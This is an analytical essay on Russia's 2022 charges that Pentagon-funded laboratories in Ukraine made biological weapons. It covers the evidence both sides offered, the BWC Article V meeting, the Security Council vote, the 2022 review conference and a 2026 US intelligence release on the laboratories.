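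## Russia's 2022 charges over laboratories in Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry said its troops had found signs that Ukraine was urgently erasing traces of a military biological programme that the Pentagon had financed. Over the next eight months Russia pursued this charge through both of the BWC's procedures for a suspected breach, one of which no state had used before. Most of the papers from both sides are public, so outsiders can compare the accusation with the evidence Russia offered and see how Russia reacted to the replies.

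### The laboratories and who paid for them

Part of the charge is true. The Pentagon did pay for work on dangerous microbes in Ukraine, under a programme that began when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The break-up left nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites scattered across many new states, along with scientists who had lost their pay and status and might sell what they knew. The United States responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, which paid to secure or destroy weapons and to give the scientists peaceful work. The programme dealt mainly with nuclear weapons at first, and its money came through the Defense Department. The money still came through the department when the programme expanded into disease laboratories, and a Pentagon body called the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) took over the spending.

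Russia was once a partner in this work. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes a science centre that Russia, the European Union, Japan and the United States set up in Moscow in 1994 to fund civilian research by former weapons scientists. Russia announced its withdrawal from the centre in 2010. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that American delegates later pointed out that Russia had benefited from joint biological research and safety work until it ended the cooperation in 2014.

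The work in Ukraine was based on an agreement that the Pentagon and the Ukrainian health ministry signed in August 2005. Its stated aim was to stop the spread of microbes, technology and knowledge that could be used to make biological weapons. The programme paid for laboratory equipment, safer storage and joint studies of diseases in people and animals. Anthrax and tularaemia, a bacterial disease that people catch from wild animals, suited the programme because thieves or weapons makers would want the microbes that cause them. The United States funded similar work at more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to American intelligence papers covered in RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*.

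### Earlier charges against Georgia and Ukraine

Zanders, a Belgian researcher who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at BWC meetings, thinks the Russian campaign probably began in Georgia in early 2008, a few months before Russia invaded Georgia. It grew after 2011, when an American-funded public health laboratory opened outside Tbilisi. Georgia later named the laboratory after Richard Lugar, a US senator who had been a main sponsor of threat reduction. Russian officials and sympathetic websites accused the laboratory of developing biological weapons. Georgia let foreign experts tour it and, with Germany, reported on the visit to the BWC parties in 2018, but the accusations continued.

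Similar stories about Ukraine had appeared by October 2013, when an online article claimed that a planned laboratory near Kharkiv was part of a network for shipping microbes to America. A Bulgarian blogger, Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, later published copies of documents about Pentagon projects in Ukraine, and Russia included some of them in its official case. China supported Russia's accusations before the war. In October 2021 the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers complained of more than 200 opaque American laboratories abroad, and on 4 February 2022 presidents Xi and Putin jointly questioned whether the United States was complying with the BWC.

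The long history of the charge does not settle whether Russian officials believed it. Zanders thinks Moscow prepared the accusation in advance and could intensify it whenever that was useful, but a government can also sincerely worry for years about foreign military funding near its borders. Still, a worried BWC party could have requested a formal consultative meeting at any time, and Russia did not request one until four months into the war.

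### The charge goes public in March 2022

On 10 March Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, presented documents that he said had come from Ukrainian laboratories. The same day the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told reporters that the experiments there "were absolutely not peaceful". Russia then took the matter to the UN Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May.

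Two of the early pieces of evidence fit an innocent explanation at least as well as a guilty one. Ukrainian scientists did destroy cultures, but Zanders reports that they were following advice from the World Health Organization, because shelling or untrained soldiers could have released the microbes. That reason would have applied whatever the cultures were for. On 8 March Victoria Nuland, a US under secretary of state, had told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was concerned Russian forces might seize the materials in them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) presented her concern as a possible sign of undercover research. But she would have had reason for concern even if the facilities kept anthrax cultures only for diagnosing sick cattle.

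The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Her deputy later said the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia's ambassador emphasised this, with some justification, since an office without inspectors would probably not know about a secret programme. Other governments still took Nakamitsu's statement seriously, having heard nothing from their own intelligence services to contradict it.

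Russia also used the accusation to justify its invasion. *Right of Reply* (Ward, 2022), a statement by the chief American delegate, quotes President Putin linking the alleged weapons work to the invasion on 16 March, three weeks into the war: "we were forced to begin this special military operation." States generally consult under Article V before going to the Security Council, but Russia went to the Council three times first, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing published for the September meeting.

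### Russia's evidence and the answers to it

Article I of the BWC bans dangerous microbes only in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Russia therefore had to show that what Ukraine kept and studied had no medical or public health justification.

Russia's main evidence concerned the Mechnikov institute in Odessa, which holds a national collection of microbes. Its *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) cites an inspection by Ukraine's health ministry that found 654 strains, including 422 of cholera, 189 of tularaemia and 32 of anthrax. The inspectors complained that the institute had no records of the strains' condition and no evidence that it needed so many tubes of the same strain. The institute had carried out only three research studies in 2018, only one of which used the living collection.

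Liddle (2022), answering for Britain in *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, said that Ukraine had recorded 32 incidents of anthrax infection between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995, so its laboratories had reason to keep samples of both. He also called Russia's term "storage unit" ambiguous, and Russia's own papers support him. Its questions to Ukraine list 422 cholera strains and 497 cholera storage units, but its *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) gives 422 as the number of storage units. The questions to Ukraine also date the inspection report to February 2018 but the inspection itself to December 2018.

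The inspectors were right to criticise the collection, which was badly kept. Part of the material had come from a company that had closed, and the institute had never checked it properly. But a weapons programme would normally choose a few potent strains and grow them in bulk. Neither Russian paper describes bulk production in Odessa, or any attempt to prepare a culture for spraying or loading into a shell.

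#### The wrong diseases

Russia also argued that the programme studied the wrong diseases. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) lists serious problems, such as 35,000 measles cases in ten months of 2018 and polio vaccination so poor that the disease had returned. It asks why the Americans paid for research on anthrax and tularaemia instead.

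The programme existed to keep dangerous microbes from people who would misuse them, and other donors paid for vaccines. The ministry's own paper mentions 3.3 million doses of polio vaccine that UNICEF bought with Canadian money. It also reports a 2011 cholera outbreak in Mariupol, sporadic anthrax in four regions and natural reservoirs of tularaemia throughout the country, which are reasons for a health service to study all three diseases.

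Russia had a better example in glanders, a disease of horses. It said that no case had ever occurred in Ukraine, although the DTRA had funded a project on it. Liddle's general reply was that a country may study a disease for preparedness and international research even if it is not common there. That is reasonable, and a threat reduction programme would have an interest in glanders because it was used as a germ weapon in the First World War. Russia also weakened its point by careless drafting, as its paper describes the project TAP-6 as a study of swine fever in wild boar and, a page later, as a study of glanders.

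#### Birds, mosquitoes and drones

Two projects dealt with infections that migratory birds and bats carry, and Russia argued that the animals "can be considered as delivery means". The United States replied that the bird studies were part of a long-running international effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization, to track avian influenza. The British experts added that Russia had produced only a preliminary research proposal and a presentation slide, and that Russian scientists do similar studies. Wild birds would make a poor weapon, because nobody can steer them and any outbreak would threaten Ukraine's own poultry first.

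The US patent office did grant the patent Russia cited, number 8,967,029, in March 2015. It covers a drone that releases infected mosquitoes and, according to its description, could disable enemy troops. Russia reasoned that because American law requires a complete description of the actual machine, the device must exist and could go into production at any time. In fact, the law requires a description good enough for a skilled person to build the invention, but doesn't require anyone to have built it. The American delegation answered that a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using an idea, and that several countries, including Russia, had granted similar patents. It suggested discussing how patent offices should handle them. Russia's criticism is partly reasonable as a matter of policy, since a state that wants to suppress biological weapons might well refuse to patent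 one. But Russia's paper does not connect the patent with any laboratory in Ukraine.

The charge about drones was weaker still. Russia claimed that the Turkish drone maker Baykar had aircraft that could carry an aerosol generator holding more than 20 litres. Its evidence was a letter about export controls in which, according to Liddle, Baykar had written that its drones could not do this. Russia had also found drones with 30-litre tanks in Ukraine, which the British experts thought were crop sprayers from the Chinese company DJI. Britain was hardly neutral in the dispute, but Russia itself had supplied the letter. A sincere accuser would have explained why Baykar was wrong, so submitting the letter as proof suggests that the officials did not care whether the charge was true.

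#### Pentagon money and "captured" papers

Russia's most plausible argument was about funding. Under a plan registered in 2018, the DTRA paid for work at 30 Ukrainian defence ministry laboratories in 14 towns. The 2005 agreement let the Pentagon ask for samples of strains and restrict information about the results. Russia also complained that the United States left projects abroad out of its annual BWC reports.

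Military funding and confidentiality clauses justify a question, but they are weak evidence of a weapons programme. Governments also restrict information about where dangerous microbes are and how they are guarded, and the Defense Department had run threat reduction from the start. The United States had also described such cooperation in reports under a different part of the treaty, Article X, which encourages parties to share biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

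To support its charge that Ukraine was involved in developing biological weapons, Russia submitted a memo from the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service. In it, officers warned that the programme gave foreigners too much access to Ukrainian laboratories. They also feared that someone might use the programme's data for "accusing our country of involvement in the development of biological weapons".

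Russian officials presented many of these papers as classified documents captured in Ukraine. Zanders found that many of the detailed project descriptions had been public for years on websites such as those of the US embassy in Kyiv and a Ukrainian science centre that worked with the programme. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings. Publication does not make a project lawful, but it undercuts the claim that Russia had exposed something hidden. The figure of 46 laboratories in Russia's questions to Ukraine also matches an American fact sheet from June 2022, whose count included clinics and diagnostic sites.

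### What Articles V and VI allow

Under Article V, BWC parties promise to consult and cooperate "in solving any problems" that arise under the treaty. The parties hold review conferences roughly every five years to examine how the treaty is working, and between 1980 and 1991 these conferences developed the Article V promise into a procedure for formal consultative meetings. Before calling such a meeting, a party can send the other state questions, talk with it privately or ask it for clarification.

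The drafters borrowed much of Article V from the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but they left out its provisions on verification. A BWC meeting therefore has no investigators and no right to visit sites. It also decides by consensus, so the accuser and the accused must both agree to any finding. In 1972 the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat pointed out that friendly states don't need such a procedure and that it fails between countries at war.

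Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party that "finds" another in breach complain to the Security Council, with "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The Council may then open an investigation, and all parties promise to cooperate with it. The parties have never settled what counts as sufficient evidence, who should investigate, or how long an inquiry should last. The negotiators dropped a planned companion resolution in which the Council would have committed itself to act on complaints and set out how to handle them without a veto.

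The Biological Weapons Convention does not require a state to consult the other parties under Article V before taking a dispute to the Security Council. It also does not say what the parties should do if the Council fails to resolve the dispute. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a complaint normally goes through the governing bodies of the OPCW, which must deal with it and can send inspectors.

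### The questions of June 2022

On 13 June Russia sent the United States its questions in a diplomatic note and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day, describing the attached documents as "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia rejected the request, and on 29 June it asked Britain, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, to convene a formal meeting. According to The Trench (2022), Zanders's website, Russia stated in its note that neither the United States nor Ukraine had replied in bilateral consultations.

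The American reply was partly a delaying move. The United States had been rebutting the accusations in public since March, so it could have answered the main claims without better copies. But a month was a short time to prepare a technical answer about dozens of projects. Russia had also spent more than three months making its case to the press and the Security Council before taking this step. Ukraine's opening statement at the September meeting did not mention any earlier consultations with Russia.

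Russia wanted the meeting in mid-July, but the parties instead held a preparatory session on 27 July. They used the rules of procedure from their last review conference because the 1997 meeting on Cuba's complaint had left them with almost none.

### The September meeting

The formal meeting opened with a short procedural session on 26 August and resumed in Geneva from 5 to 9 September, chaired by György Molnár of Hungary. Fewer than half of the treaty's parties took part. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89, along with Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The sessions were closed and nobody kept summary records, but states could publish their own papers, and Think Global Health later counted at least 71 public documents. The Cuban meeting had produced one public report, on procedure.

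Russia presented its case on 5 September. Ukraine and the United States answered that day and the next, and other governments gave their views on 7 September. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* sorts the states into five groups based on their statements. The table leaves out Ukraine and the United States because they were the accused.

| Position on Russia's charges | Number of states | Examples |
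|---|---|---|
| Alleged a breach of the treaty | 1 | Russia |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and saw questions to answer, without alleging a breach | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| Rejected the charges | 42 | EU members, Norway, Switzerland |
| Neither supported nor rejected them, but backed the treaty and its consultations | 12 | Chile, South Africa |
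| Left no written view | 25 | Jordan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

Press reports often gave the result as 35 states for the United States and seven for Russia. This overstates Russia's support, because none of the seven said that the United States or Ukraine had broken the treaty. China came closest, adding its own list of questions and supporting taking the matter further. Iran defended Russia's right to call the meeting and asked the United States for transparency, but it did not sign Russia's closing statement. Another 25 states were silent, some perhaps to keep their views private, and the twelve neutral states mostly asked for a verification system.

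Many of the 42 states that rejected the charges were allies of the United States, so their number is weak evidence about the laboratories, and their reasons are better evidence. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting* (2022) concluded that the work complied with the treaty, based on the "nature and credibility" of what each side had presented. Switzerland, which belongs to no military alliance, also concluded that Russia's material was not enough to infer a breach.

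#### A conclusion drafted in advance

On the first day of the September session, other delegates learned that Russia was already circulating a joint statement on the outcome. According to Ward, the draft concluded that the United States and Ukraine had failed to answer Russia's questions, although neither had begun to present its answers. Zanders reports the same early draft. Neither is a neutral witness, since Ward spoke for one of the accused countries and Zanders had worked with European delegations, but nothing in Russia's published statements contradicts them.

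Diplomats often draft closing texts before a meeting, so an early draft does not by itself show bad faith, but this one made a factual claim about answers that nobody had heard yet. Belarus presented the statement on the last day, with China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe as co-sponsors. Zimbabwe is not on the meeting's list of participants.

The Russian delegation kept raising new points while the others dealt with earlier ones, so the accused could never finish answering. One diplomat told Zanders that Russia was not interested in answers and wanted to justify the war and put its opponents on the defensive. That is a hostile reading, but it fits the early draft. The final report recorded that "no consensus was reached". The consensus rule made this outcome nearly certain from the start, and the head of the Russian delegation immediately cited it as a reason to go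 further and use Article VI.

### The complaint and the vote

On 24 October Russia lodged its complaint with the Security Council. The 310-page dossier contained the same material that the BWC parties had seen in September. Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would report by 30 November, in time for the BWC review conference. The Council voted on 2 November, so the commission would have had 28 days to agree on its methods, investigate and write its findings.

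Russia and the United States would have sat on the commission, but Ukraine would not. The draft did not specify a chair, any methods or how members would reach a conclusion. Russia's ambassador spoke of "dispatching" the commission, which suggested visits, but the draft did not provide for any. Any visit would have needed Ukraine's consent, even in areas that Russian troops held. Russia had also controlled its evidence for months with no outside witness, so nobody could have ruled out tampering.

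Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes two rounds of talks on the draft. Some members asked for the investigation to have a precise mandate and structure, since it would be a model for later ones. Russia put the text to a vote unchanged. Russia and China voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained.

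#### Why ten states abstained

An abstention had the same practical effect as a vote against, because the draft needed nine votes in favour. Zanders reports that the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together to avoid showing their divisions. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) summarises the explanations that nine of them gave, which were quite different. Albania and Ireland dismissed the evidence outright. Mexico said that Russia had not met the conditions of Article VI and that 28 days was unrealistic. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation. The United Arab Emirates thought the Council should first agree broadly on when and how to use Article VI. India preferred consultation and a verification protocol. Gabon, which had called for an impartial inquiry a few days earlier, did not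 explain its vote.

Norway gave the clearest account of why a state that rejected the charges would abstain. Explaining her vote, Norway's deputy ambassador said abstention was necessary to protect "future good faith requests under Article Six" (Heimerback 2022, *SC*). Norway had read the annexes and found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It thought the documents pointed to peaceful cooperation and that Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation. Heimerback also objected that Russia had "taken the pen" by drafting the resolution on its own complaint. Russia could do this because it sits on the Council, whereas a treaty party without a seat would have had to find a member to do it.

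Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. The members' public explanations support a lower number, because India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates spoke mainly about procedure and Gabon did not speak. Still, no elected member judged Russia's case strong enough to justify the commission it proposed.

#### Whether the vote was procedural

Lawyers and diplomats still disagree about whether this vote was procedural. If setting up an inquiry under Article VI is procedural, the veto does not apply, and any nine Security Council members could start one, even against a permanent member or its ally.

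Zanders thinks the vote was procedural. Russia had asked the Council to consider its draft resolution creating a commission, not to judge the complaint. The president of the Council also announced that the draft had failed to obtain the required number of votes. When a draft is vetoed, the president usually attributes the result to the negative vote of a permanent member. Diplomats from several elected members agreed with Zanders, but lawyers for at least one permanent member thought the matter was substantive.

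The wording of the announcement proves little, however, because the president would have used the same words for a substantive resolution with only two votes in favour. According to Security Council Report, a permanent member's vote against a draft is not a veto if the draft gets fewer than nine votes in favour.

The Council has been inconsistent about whether a permanent member can veto an inquiry. In July 1952 it treated the Soviet vote against an inquiry into the Korean germ warfare charges as a veto, which implies that the inquiry was a matter of substance. In 1959 it set up a subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against, after the president ruled that the decision was procedural. The 2022 vote did not settle the question, because two votes in favour were too few whether or not the veto applied.

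### Would an innocent state have welcomed the investigation?

China's ambassador told the Council that a fair and transparent investigation could settle the concerns and strengthen the treaty. Many people would go further and ask why the United States would block an inquiry if it had nothing to hide. In the Korean War, the accusers' refusal of a neutral inquiry was a strong sign against them, so it would be inconsistent to ignore a refusal by the accused.

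There are good reasons to investigate even doubtful charges. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), a network of independent observers, reported that experienced analysts had found no support for the allegations in Russia's published material. It still argued that such allegations need careful examination, because untested ones take up the parties' time and raise doubts about whether the treaty can deal with a real breach. The United States bears some responsibility for the lack of a neutral body to test such charges. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have given the BWC an inspectorate. It had proposed another kind of inquiry in 1952, but did not do so in the November debate.

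The American vote against the draft is almost no evidence of guilt, because an innocent government could have foreseen the problems with Russia's proposed commission as easily as a guilty one. Russia would have sat on the commission and could have refused to accept any finding that cleared the accused. Six of the members had already rejected the charges in Geneva and China had lent Russia some support, so the commission would most likely have split too, and Russia could then have cited the split as proof that its questions were still open. There was also reason to doubt that an investigation would end the charges, since letting foreign experts into the Lugar laboratory had not ended them there.

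The African members' votes also count against the argument. Gabon, Ghana and Kenya had all spoken in favour of independent investigation or established fact-finding mechanisms the week before, but none of them supported this commission. If Russia had wanted an inquiry above all, it could have accepted the requests for a clear mandate and tried to win their support.

The Secretary-General's investigators could not have stepped in, because Russia had not alleged any use of biological weapons. In the same weeks, Russia also accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. A neutral inspectorate, the IAEA, did exist for that charge, and the Ukrainian government invited its inspectors to the sites Russia had named.

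## What an accuser gains when few states believe the charge

Russia's 2022 campaign failed badly if judged by how governments responded. At the Geneva meeting, 42 states rejected its charges and none joined it in alleging a breach. Two months later, the Security Council rejected its proposal for a commission.

That conclusion assumes that Russia made the charge to convince other governments that Ukraine and the United States had broken the treaty, that the votes and statements show whether it convinced them, and that an accuser gains nothing else of value when it convinces few governments.

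The premise about votes is fairly sound. Votes don't measure belief exactly, but that record doesn't show majority support. The premise about Russia's purpose is weaker. Zanders argues that Russia used the BWC's procedures knowing that they could not resolve the matter. States sometimes bring hopeless complaints sincerely, as Cuba probably did in 1997. But officials who don't care whether a charge is true may not care much whether foreign diplomats believe it.

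The argument's last premise is wrong, because an accusation can benefit the accuser in several ways even if most states don't accept it. The evidence that Russia obtained these benefits is much stronger for some than for others.

### A reason for the war

On 13 May 2022 Russia's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that the laboratories had been a real threat to Russia. Zanders reports that he offered this as a justification for the "special military operation". President Putin had made the same connection in March.

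When Putin announced the invasion on 24 February, he spoke about NATO, the Donbas and the possibility of Ukrainian nuclear weapons, but did not mention laboratories. The defence ministry announced its discovery ten days later. A threat found after the invasion cannot have been Russia's reason for invading.

The legal argument was weak too. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and keeping cholera cultures is not one. Even a proven breach of the BWC would have allowed Russia to complain to the UN Security Council but would not have given it the right to send in troops.

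The charge probably did more for Russia at home, where the state controlled the main broadcasters and no foreign delegation could answer it. The Russian parliament opened a commission of inquiry into the laboratories on 31 March 2022, which kept the subject on the official agenda until it reported on 11 April 2023. It is hard to know how many Russians the charge persuaded. In March 2022 the state had made it a crime to spread "false information" about the army, so people had good reason to be careful about what they told pollsters.

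Russia also made a smaller gain in Geneva. For a week in September 2022, Ukrainian officials had to discuss details such as test tubes in Odessa while their country was under attack. A senior diplomat told Zanders that Russian delegates kept interrupting other speakers, especially when they mentioned the war.

### Cover for the accuser's own conduct

Western governments feared that the charge was meant to prepare for an attack. On 9 March 2022 the White House press secretary warned that Russia might use chemical or biological weapons in Ukraine, or stage an attack and blame it on others. Two weeks later NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Russia seemed to be creating a pretext. On 24 March NATO leaders threatened "severe consequences" if Russia used such weapons. The same day, the G7 governments warned against their use and denounced the laboratory story as disinformation.

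No biological attack is known to have followed. That doesn't prove the warnings wrong, because warning of an attack may deter it, but the theory lacks its main confirmation. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. The finding is poor evidence that the laboratory charges were a cover for chloropicrin use, because it came two years after them and concerned a chemical weapon rather than a biological one.

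The G7 statement also went further than the evidence allowed when it described Ukraine as in full compliance with its non-proliferation agreements. There were good reasons to disbelieve Russia, but no inspectorate had checked Ukraine's compliance with the BWC.

An accusation can also draw attention away from the accuser's own conduct. The State Department has said for years that Russia keeps an offensive biological weapons programme. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University in Virginia, describes a new laboratory of the highest containment level at a Russian military virology site that has worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox. Such a laboratory also has defensive uses, and outsiders should apply the standard they applied to the laboratories in Ukraine, that the presence of microbes alone does not establish a breach. But Russia benefits, whether or not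 it planned to, when delegates discuss Odessa instead of the Russian site.

### Laboratories that work together

Zanders writes that by the end of the 2000s, Russia saw American-funded biological work in neighbouring countries as incompatible with its security interests. If so, Russia would gain from ending the work, and the charge could help to end it even if no one believed it. A health ministry that accepts money for a new laboratory may have to spend years denying that the laboratory makes weapons. Some ministries will decide that the equipment isn't worth the trouble.

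Much of the American assistance to Ukraine counted as peaceful cooperation under Article X. In Geneva in 2022, several representatives from poorer countries worried that the accusations, and an inquiry without proper rules, might discredit such projects generally. Some of their countries also sat on the Security Council and abstained in the November vote. These worries aren't evidence that any project closed.

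Russia also attacked the BWC's yearly reports. It dismissed the UN's statements on Ukraine because UN officials relied on Ukraine's own reports and could not check them. That objection applies to every party's reports, including Russia's. If parties expected others to dismiss their reports, they might stop sending them. There was no sign of this by 2022, when the number of reports reached a record.

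### The review conference of 2022

The clearest gain came at the BWC's ninth review conference, which opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022, less than four weeks after the Council vote, and ran until 16 December.

Review conferences matter more for the BWC than for most treaties because its text is short and no organisation exists to interpret it. At each conference, the parties go through the treaty article by article and record what they agree each article means. In 2022 they needed to agree on what evidence an Article VI complaint should contain and what happens after the Security Council rejects one.

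According to Lentzos in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, a committee of all the parties met nearly a dozen times to go through the treaty's articles but could not reach consensus. A draft final declaration that the president presented at the last meeting also failed. The final document had two parts instead of the usual three, with no article-by-article review and no declaration. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty for many years, thought the missing declaration was perhaps the greater loss, because it would have contained the parties' joint political commitment to the ban.

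According to Zanders, Russia blocked any language that mentioned the consultative meeting, the Security Council meeting or their outcomes. Other states in turn blocked the wording that Russia wanted under Articles V and VI. The refusals differed in kind, because Russia was preventing the conference from recording a meeting and a vote that had taken place.

Russia had accepted a mention of the dispute a few weeks earlier. On 1 November the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its annual resolution on the BWC without a vote. A new paragraph noted that Russia had requested the September meeting and presented its questions, that Ukraine and the United States had responded, and that there had been no consensus. This wording did not hurt Russia, since it left the questions open. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's draft the next day, and a review that recorded the rejection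 would have been less favorable to Russia.

Russia soon made use of the missing record. In August 2023 it raised the laboratories several times in the working group that the conference had set up on strengthening the treaty. On the second-to-last day, its delegation argued that its questions remained unanswered because the consultative meeting had ended without consensus. The chair replied that the matter was not on the agenda. Russia then submitted its questions as a working paper, which obliged the group to consider them. The next day it added that a party could use Article V as often as it liked, and that Russia might resume the process whenever it obtained new evidence.

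#### How much time the charge took

The working group has 15 days a year for seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and help for states that suffer an attack. Time spent on Ukraine leaves less for those subjects. Disinformation about the war dominated the First Committee's 2022 debate on non-nuclear weapons of mass destruction, according to Lentzos.

Russia also used an unrelated vote to repeat the charge. That autumn 182 states voted for a resolution supporting the 1925 Geneva Protocol, while Israel and the United States abstained, as they usually do. Russia cited the American abstention to argue that Ukraine and the United States had to "disclose their bioweapons programs as soon as possible".

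Still, Russia's charge does not explain most of the BWC's slowness. The parties had made little progress for two decades before it. The review conference that began in 2001 also ended without a final declaration, after the United States demanded an end to the talks on an inspection protocol. The recorded interruptions from the laboratory charges after 2022 took up only parts of a few meetings.

### The case that the treaty held

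Many supporters of the BWC read the events of 2022 more favourably, and they have a reasonable case. Russia used every procedure the treaty offers and did not obtain a finding against anyone. States from different regions looked at its evidence and declined to act on it. Russia itself appealed throughout to the ban on biological weapons, accusing others of breaking it. No government has used the charge as an excuse to leave the treaty.

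The review conference also made some progress. Its working group has a mandate to consider compliance and verification, including "possible legally-binding measures", a subject the parties had mostly avoided since 2001. The conference added a fourth post to the treaty's three-person support unit. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, said this was "as far as we could go".

Russia was also isolated, at least on paper. BWC parties organise themselves in regional groups, and during the conference Russia announced that it was leaving the Eastern European Group to form a new group with no other members, a clear sign that it had fallen out with its neighbours. But the conference agreed that the new group would function on the same footing as the others, so Russia now has the standing of a regional group without having to consult other states.

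Votes in the First Committee suggest that Russia neither lost nor gained much support by making the charge. In 2022 Russia proposed a resolution on the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, and the committee rejected it by 65 votes to 30, with 77 abstentions. Lentzos notes that the figures were very similar in 2020 and 2021, before the invasion and the main accusations. Russia's vote on this closely related subject should have fallen if the campaign had badly damaged its standing on biological weapons, and risen if the campaign had won converts.

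Both views can be right because they address different questions. The rejection protected Ukraine and the United States from an adverse finding and left the ban intact, but Russia could still gain from the accusation without a finding, and the case remained open.

### Belief outside governments

Diplomats have specialists who can tell a diagnostic collection from a weapons stockpile, but most other people heard about "biolabs" in passing. Their opinions are difficult to measure because the story combines a true claim, that the United States funded laboratories in Ukraine, with a false one, that those laboratories made weapons. A survey question that mentions only "US biolabs" doesn't distinguish people who believe only the first claim from those who also believe the second. An official who flatly denies the whole story looks dishonest to anyone who later learns about the funding.

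Zanders warned in 2023 that people can remember enough of a debunked story to become suspicious again years later. He meant the public in general, but the revival came from the top of the American government. Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress, spoke publicly about the laboratories in March 2022, and critics accused her of repeating Russian propaganda. She pointed out at the time that people were confusing "biolabs" with "bioweapons labs". President Trump later made her director of national intelligence, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies.

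### The American release of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 her office, the ODNI, published a press release and a set of slides. The release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), announced new evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. It alleged that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence, and that many of the laboratories had worked on dangerous microbes with little oversight. It said some of this work was gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. ODNI blamed the Biden administration and Anthony Fauci, for decades the US government's leading infectious disease official.

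The release is aimed at American officials and is about concealment and safety. It does not mention biological weapons or the BWC and accuses no state of breaking a treaty, so it is not a compliance accusation.

#### What the slides contain

One of the four slides reproduces an intelligence memo about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* (Macias, 2026) reports that the memo dealt with a veterinary laboratory in Kharkiv that had received Pentagon money. The laboratory held hundreds of samples of dangerous microbes, including the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. The memo warned that the laboratory might be damaged or captured in the war, and that Russia might use it for propaganda. The slide also notes that Russia had accused the United States of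 weapons work in a basement there.

Another slide has a map and the heading "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported". It lists microbes including anthrax, plague, tularaemia, Ebola, Marburg and SARS, and mentions American training for Ukrainian scientists. One line reads "Storage of BW [biological warfare] Pathogens from Soviet Era".

A third slide, in the set published by ODNI (2026), describes four laboratories that the United States built:

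| Laboratory | Cost to the United States | Permit to work with dangerous microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Kherson diagnostic laboratory | $1.73 million | In progress |
| Institute of Veterinary Medicine | $2.11 million | In progress |
| Central Reference Laboratory, Odessa | $3.49 million | Issued September 2010 |
| Zakarpattia diagnostic laboratory | $1.92 million | Issued March 2012 |

The last slide is meant to show a "web of connections" between the laboratories and the American "BW Defense Industry", meaning companies and institutes that work on protection against biological weapons. According to its caption, the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other highly infectious viruses.

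#### What they leave out

None of the lists, tables or captions on the slides alleges that Ukraine or the United States developed, produced or stored a weapon. They don't describe bulk production, a means of delivery or a gain-of-function experiment, which would involve altering a virus to make it more dangerous rather than only studying its genome.

The slides are also weak evidence of a cover-up. The table cites the American embassy's website as its source on the permits for two of the four laboratories. Zanders had found descriptions of many of the projects on the same website three years earlier. The Pentagon had published a count of 46 Ukrainian facilities in June 2022, so the figure of "over 40" was already public.

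The Pandora Report made a more damaging criticism. It said that no slide came from a finished intelligence product, that the memo was a draft with redacted comments still in its margins, and that the map was grossly inaccurate. It also endorsed right-wing activist Laura Loomer's finding that the last two slides came directly from a Russian briefing. The figures on those slides came from the US government and an American contractor. On this account, Russia had collected American data for its case against the United States, and an American intelligence office then published Russia's version under its own logo. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called the release a "nothing burger".

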